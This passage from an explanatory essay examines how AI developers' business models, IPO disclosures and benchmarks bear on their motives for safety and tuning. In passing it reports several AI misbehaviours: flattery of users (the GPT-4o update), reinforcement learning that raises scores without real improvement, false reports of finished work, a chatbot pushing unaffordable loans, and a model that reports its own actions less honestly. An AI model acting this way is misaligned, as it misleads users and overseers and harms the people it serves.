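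Holmström and Milgrom also considered giving the tasks that are hard to measure to a separate group, so that no bonus gives its members a reason to neglect them. OpenAI's Model Behavior team was somewhat like such a group, since its job was to judge tone. But separating the work helps only if the group's judgement affects the release, and in April 2025 OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test than to the team's judgement.

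The analogy with a developer's metrics is imperfect. In the economists' model, effort on one task takes away from another, but an explained correction can both please the café owner and inform her. A developer can also improve its measurements, as OpenAI did when it added a sycophancy test. However, a worker's extra effort on a measured task usually produces something useful, while reinforcement learning can raise a score without improving anything, so the damage can be worse than in the example. The employer in the model also knows what it wants, but a developer's leaders may disagree about how many users they would give up for more candid answers.

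### Subscriptions, business customers and advertising

How a company makes money also affects which habits are worth tuning for. In an invented example, a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 300 messages that cost the company one cent each to answer, so the company keeps $17. If tuning makes her send 900 messages, it keeps only $11. With no subscription and two cents of advertising revenue per message, the same increase would raise the company's profit from $3 to $9. A subscription company mainly needs her to renew, which heavy users may be more likely to do, while an advertising company earns more from each extra message.

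Neither arrangement reliably discourages flattery. A subscriber may renew because the chatbot makes her feel good, as many of GPT-4o's defenders did.

Business customers can be harder to flatter. The manager who buys the model often isn't the person chatting with it, and the firm may check the results against its own records. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that this makes commercial success and safety compatible. He told Fortune that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, which he also considered necessary to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). The argument is persuasive for faults that hurt the buyer, such as deleted data or a false report of finished work. It is weaker for harm to other people, since a firm might be pleased with a sales chatbot that talks customers into loans they can't afford.

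Businesses often pay for AI models by usage, so a developer earns more from long answers and agents that keep working, at least until customers object to the cost. Businesses also want few refusals. For example, a security company that tests its clients' systems may switch from a cautious model to one that complies.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading American developers, now depend mainly on business customers. PitchBook (2026) put these customers' share of Anthropic's revenue at 80% in June 2026. That autumn, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said businesses brought in most of his company's revenue, up from 30% in earlier periods (Ryan, 2026). TechCentral.ie (2026) names the coding tool Codex as a key reason for the shift. OpenAI therefore probably has weaker commercial reasons to please individual users, relative to the rest of its business, than when it launched the GPT-4o update.

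According to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), Anthropic's share prospectus calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people who like Claude at home then recommend it at work. A few large customers can have more influence than millions of individuals. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that two of them provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue and had no long-term contracts. If one of them complained about refusals, Anthropic would have a strong commercial reason to respond.

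In January 2026, OpenAI announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States, for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, Go. It said that advertisers would not influence the answers and that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Even if businesses provide most of OpenAI's revenue, advertising gives it a new reason to increase use among people who pay little or nothing. If the answers get worse, these people can stop using the service, but they have little or no spending to take elsewhere.

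### What Anthropic told investors

A company takes on more legal risk when it describes its motives in a prospectus than in a blog post. A prospectus is the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, and investors can sue over false statements or important omissions in it. The State of AI, a small news site, argues that Anthropic's warnings to investors therefore deserve more weight than its public warnings, which had also helped its brand.

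Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, after Reuters described a confidential draft in September. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, but Sam Altman then postponed its listing until 2027, calling the present an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). OpenAI therefore has no public risk factors to compare with Anthropic's.

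In its draft IPO filing, Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and their returns uncertain, according to Wang and Soni's (2026) *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* adds that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. The draft did not disclose what Anthropic spends on safety, but the company had separately said that safety work received about 6% of its AI research computing power in a sample week in July. In the filed version, Anthropic warned that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

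Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed a training run and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

**Reputation.** Anthropic said that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and results. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that it also described deciding whether a model is safe enough to release as a judgement call that it could get wrong. Another company's mistake could hurt it too. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to want strict rules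 for its competitors.

Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue, according to Yeni Şafak. In the draft, Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". It also warned in the filing that it might have to withdraw or retrain a released model "at significant expense", The New Republic reports. So there are commercial reasons both to release models quickly and to find faults before release.

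These statements support the "against" under revenue in the table for Anthropic's delays. But postponing a training run reduces revenue later than holding back a finished model would. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers kept access to all of Anthropic's current models. The transfer of staff hurts Anthropic sooner. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the people moving to safety work include senior technical leaders, who would otherwise have been improving models.

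A long list of risks in an IPO filing is weak evidence of sincerity, because companies have a legal reason to include anything that might go wrong. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share listings, as saying that sprawling lists are common. Anthropic's 93 pages are still unusual compared with SpaceX's 38. Anthropic's specific statements that could put investors off, such as its warning that safety measures may slow its progress, are better evidence.

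Anthropic also had reasons to reassure investors. In the draft, it said "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. Zvi Mowshowitz read the filed version closely and argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He concluded that, apart from admitting evaluators, it would slow down only together with its competitors. A month later, Anthropic announced its own 14-day wait, which is short but counts slightly against his reading.

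Shareholders can't use their votes to force Anthropic's founders to release models faster. Mowshowitz explains that a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Anthropic also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could afford a delay that would ruin a smaller company. Investors can still put pressure on Anthropic by selling their shares, which would make it harder for the company to raise money and would reduce the wealth of staff who own shares.

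### The share price on 30 November

Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, the day Amodei published his essay on the delay. They gained 15.86% on the day, according to CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026). These gains may not mean that investors were rewarding the company for putting safety first.

But MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes after the close that day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of the essay. CFi.CN also lists new "buy" ratings from several banks and bargain hunting after the shares had fallen below their issue price of $83. The shares had already risen about 11% on the previous trading day, before the essay appeared, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026).

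Economists often estimate the effect of an announcement by subtracting the return they would otherwise have expected:

$$\text{abnormal return} = R_{\text{stock}} - (\alpha + \beta R_{\text{market}})$$

$R_{\text{stock}}$ and $R_{\text{market}}$ are the day's returns on the share and on the market. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how the share usually moves with the market, and researchers normally estimate them from months of trading. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days, and their price had swung widely. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) gives a first price of $111.50 on 19 November and a low of $73.85 on 25 November, a fall of 34%. Even a good estimate of a normal day's return wouldn't separate the essay's effect from the effects of the index change and the new ratings.

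Joining an index doesn't always raise a share's price. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). The fall shows that many other things affect a single day's price, but it is not evidence that the essay caused Anthropic's rise.

Investors also already knew about part of the delay from the October prospectus, though the restart date and the 14-day wait were new. Tech Trenches accepts that the index buying makes the cause of the rise unclear, but says the market did not see the six-week delay as a cost. That is uncertain too, because the price might have risen further without the delay. If investors did welcome the delay, the decision would be weaker evidence of a safety motive, because it would also have served Anthropic's commercial interest.

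### What developers' documents leave out

The most direct evidence of a developer's motives for everyday tuning would be a written rule for what to do when two aims conflict. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) looked for such rules in the public documents for six model families from five companies: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. He asked ten questions about each family, including who chose the aims, how the developer ranked them, who judged the answers and what happened to the data.

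All the developers named helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness as aims. They rarely explained which should take priority when they conflicted, and it was often unclear who had chosen the aims. Chalkidis objects to calling such aims "human values" when most are narrow goals for a commercial service.

The developers were more open about the mechanics, and mostly explained how judges compared answers and how they used the resulting data in training. They gave much less detail about how they selected and trained the judges, how the judges' backgrounds might have affected the results, or how they chose prompts and filtered data. Recent documents contained less about human feedback than early ones, which makes it harder to learn who did the work and under what conditions.

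If a developer writes only that its model should be helpful, harmless and truthful, outsiders can't tell whether the developer would accept fewer return visits in exchange for more candid answers. Meta's published rule for switching between Llama 2's two reward models was more useful, because it gave the safety score below which the safety model was used instead of the helpfulness model.

The audit covers documents, so a rule missing from them may still exist inside the company. It also predates Anthropic's constitution of January 2026. Even a detailed specification doesn't include the weights given to users' votes and other reward signals, and a commercial motive could have most of its effect through those weights.

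### Safety scores that rise with capability

Good safety scores don't always reflect a safety motive, because a company can improve on some safety tests just by building a more capable model, which it would do for commercial reasons anyway. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined many models' results on standard ability tests into one capability score, then measured how closely the results of each safety test followed it. Many followed it closely, including those of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The researchers use "safetywashing" to mean presenting such capability improvements as progress on safety.

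The Brier score, a common measure of a model's probabilities, shows how this happens. It averages the squared gap between the probability a model gives its answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. For a model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, the score is

$$0.6 \times (1-0.6)^2 + 0.4 \times (0-0.6)^2 = 0.24$$

A model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time has a Brier score of 0.09. Both models have a calibration error of zero, so the better score comes entirely from knowing more. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score tracked capability much more closely than calibration error did. They recommended that safety researchers focus on measures that don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

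One reply is that users benefit from a safer model whether the improvement came from safety research or a larger training run. The correlation is also across models, and the companies with the most capable models may spend the most on safety tuning. Some of the apparent effect of capability could therefore come from that tuning.

Neither reply makes a rising score good evidence of motive. Safety may also stop improving with capability, even if the two have been correlated in the past. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily on hard tasks than earlier models, but its reports of its own actions were less honest than its predecessor's. Results that additional capability would not have improved are more useful for judging a developer's motives, especially if the developer accepted lower sales or a later release to improve them.
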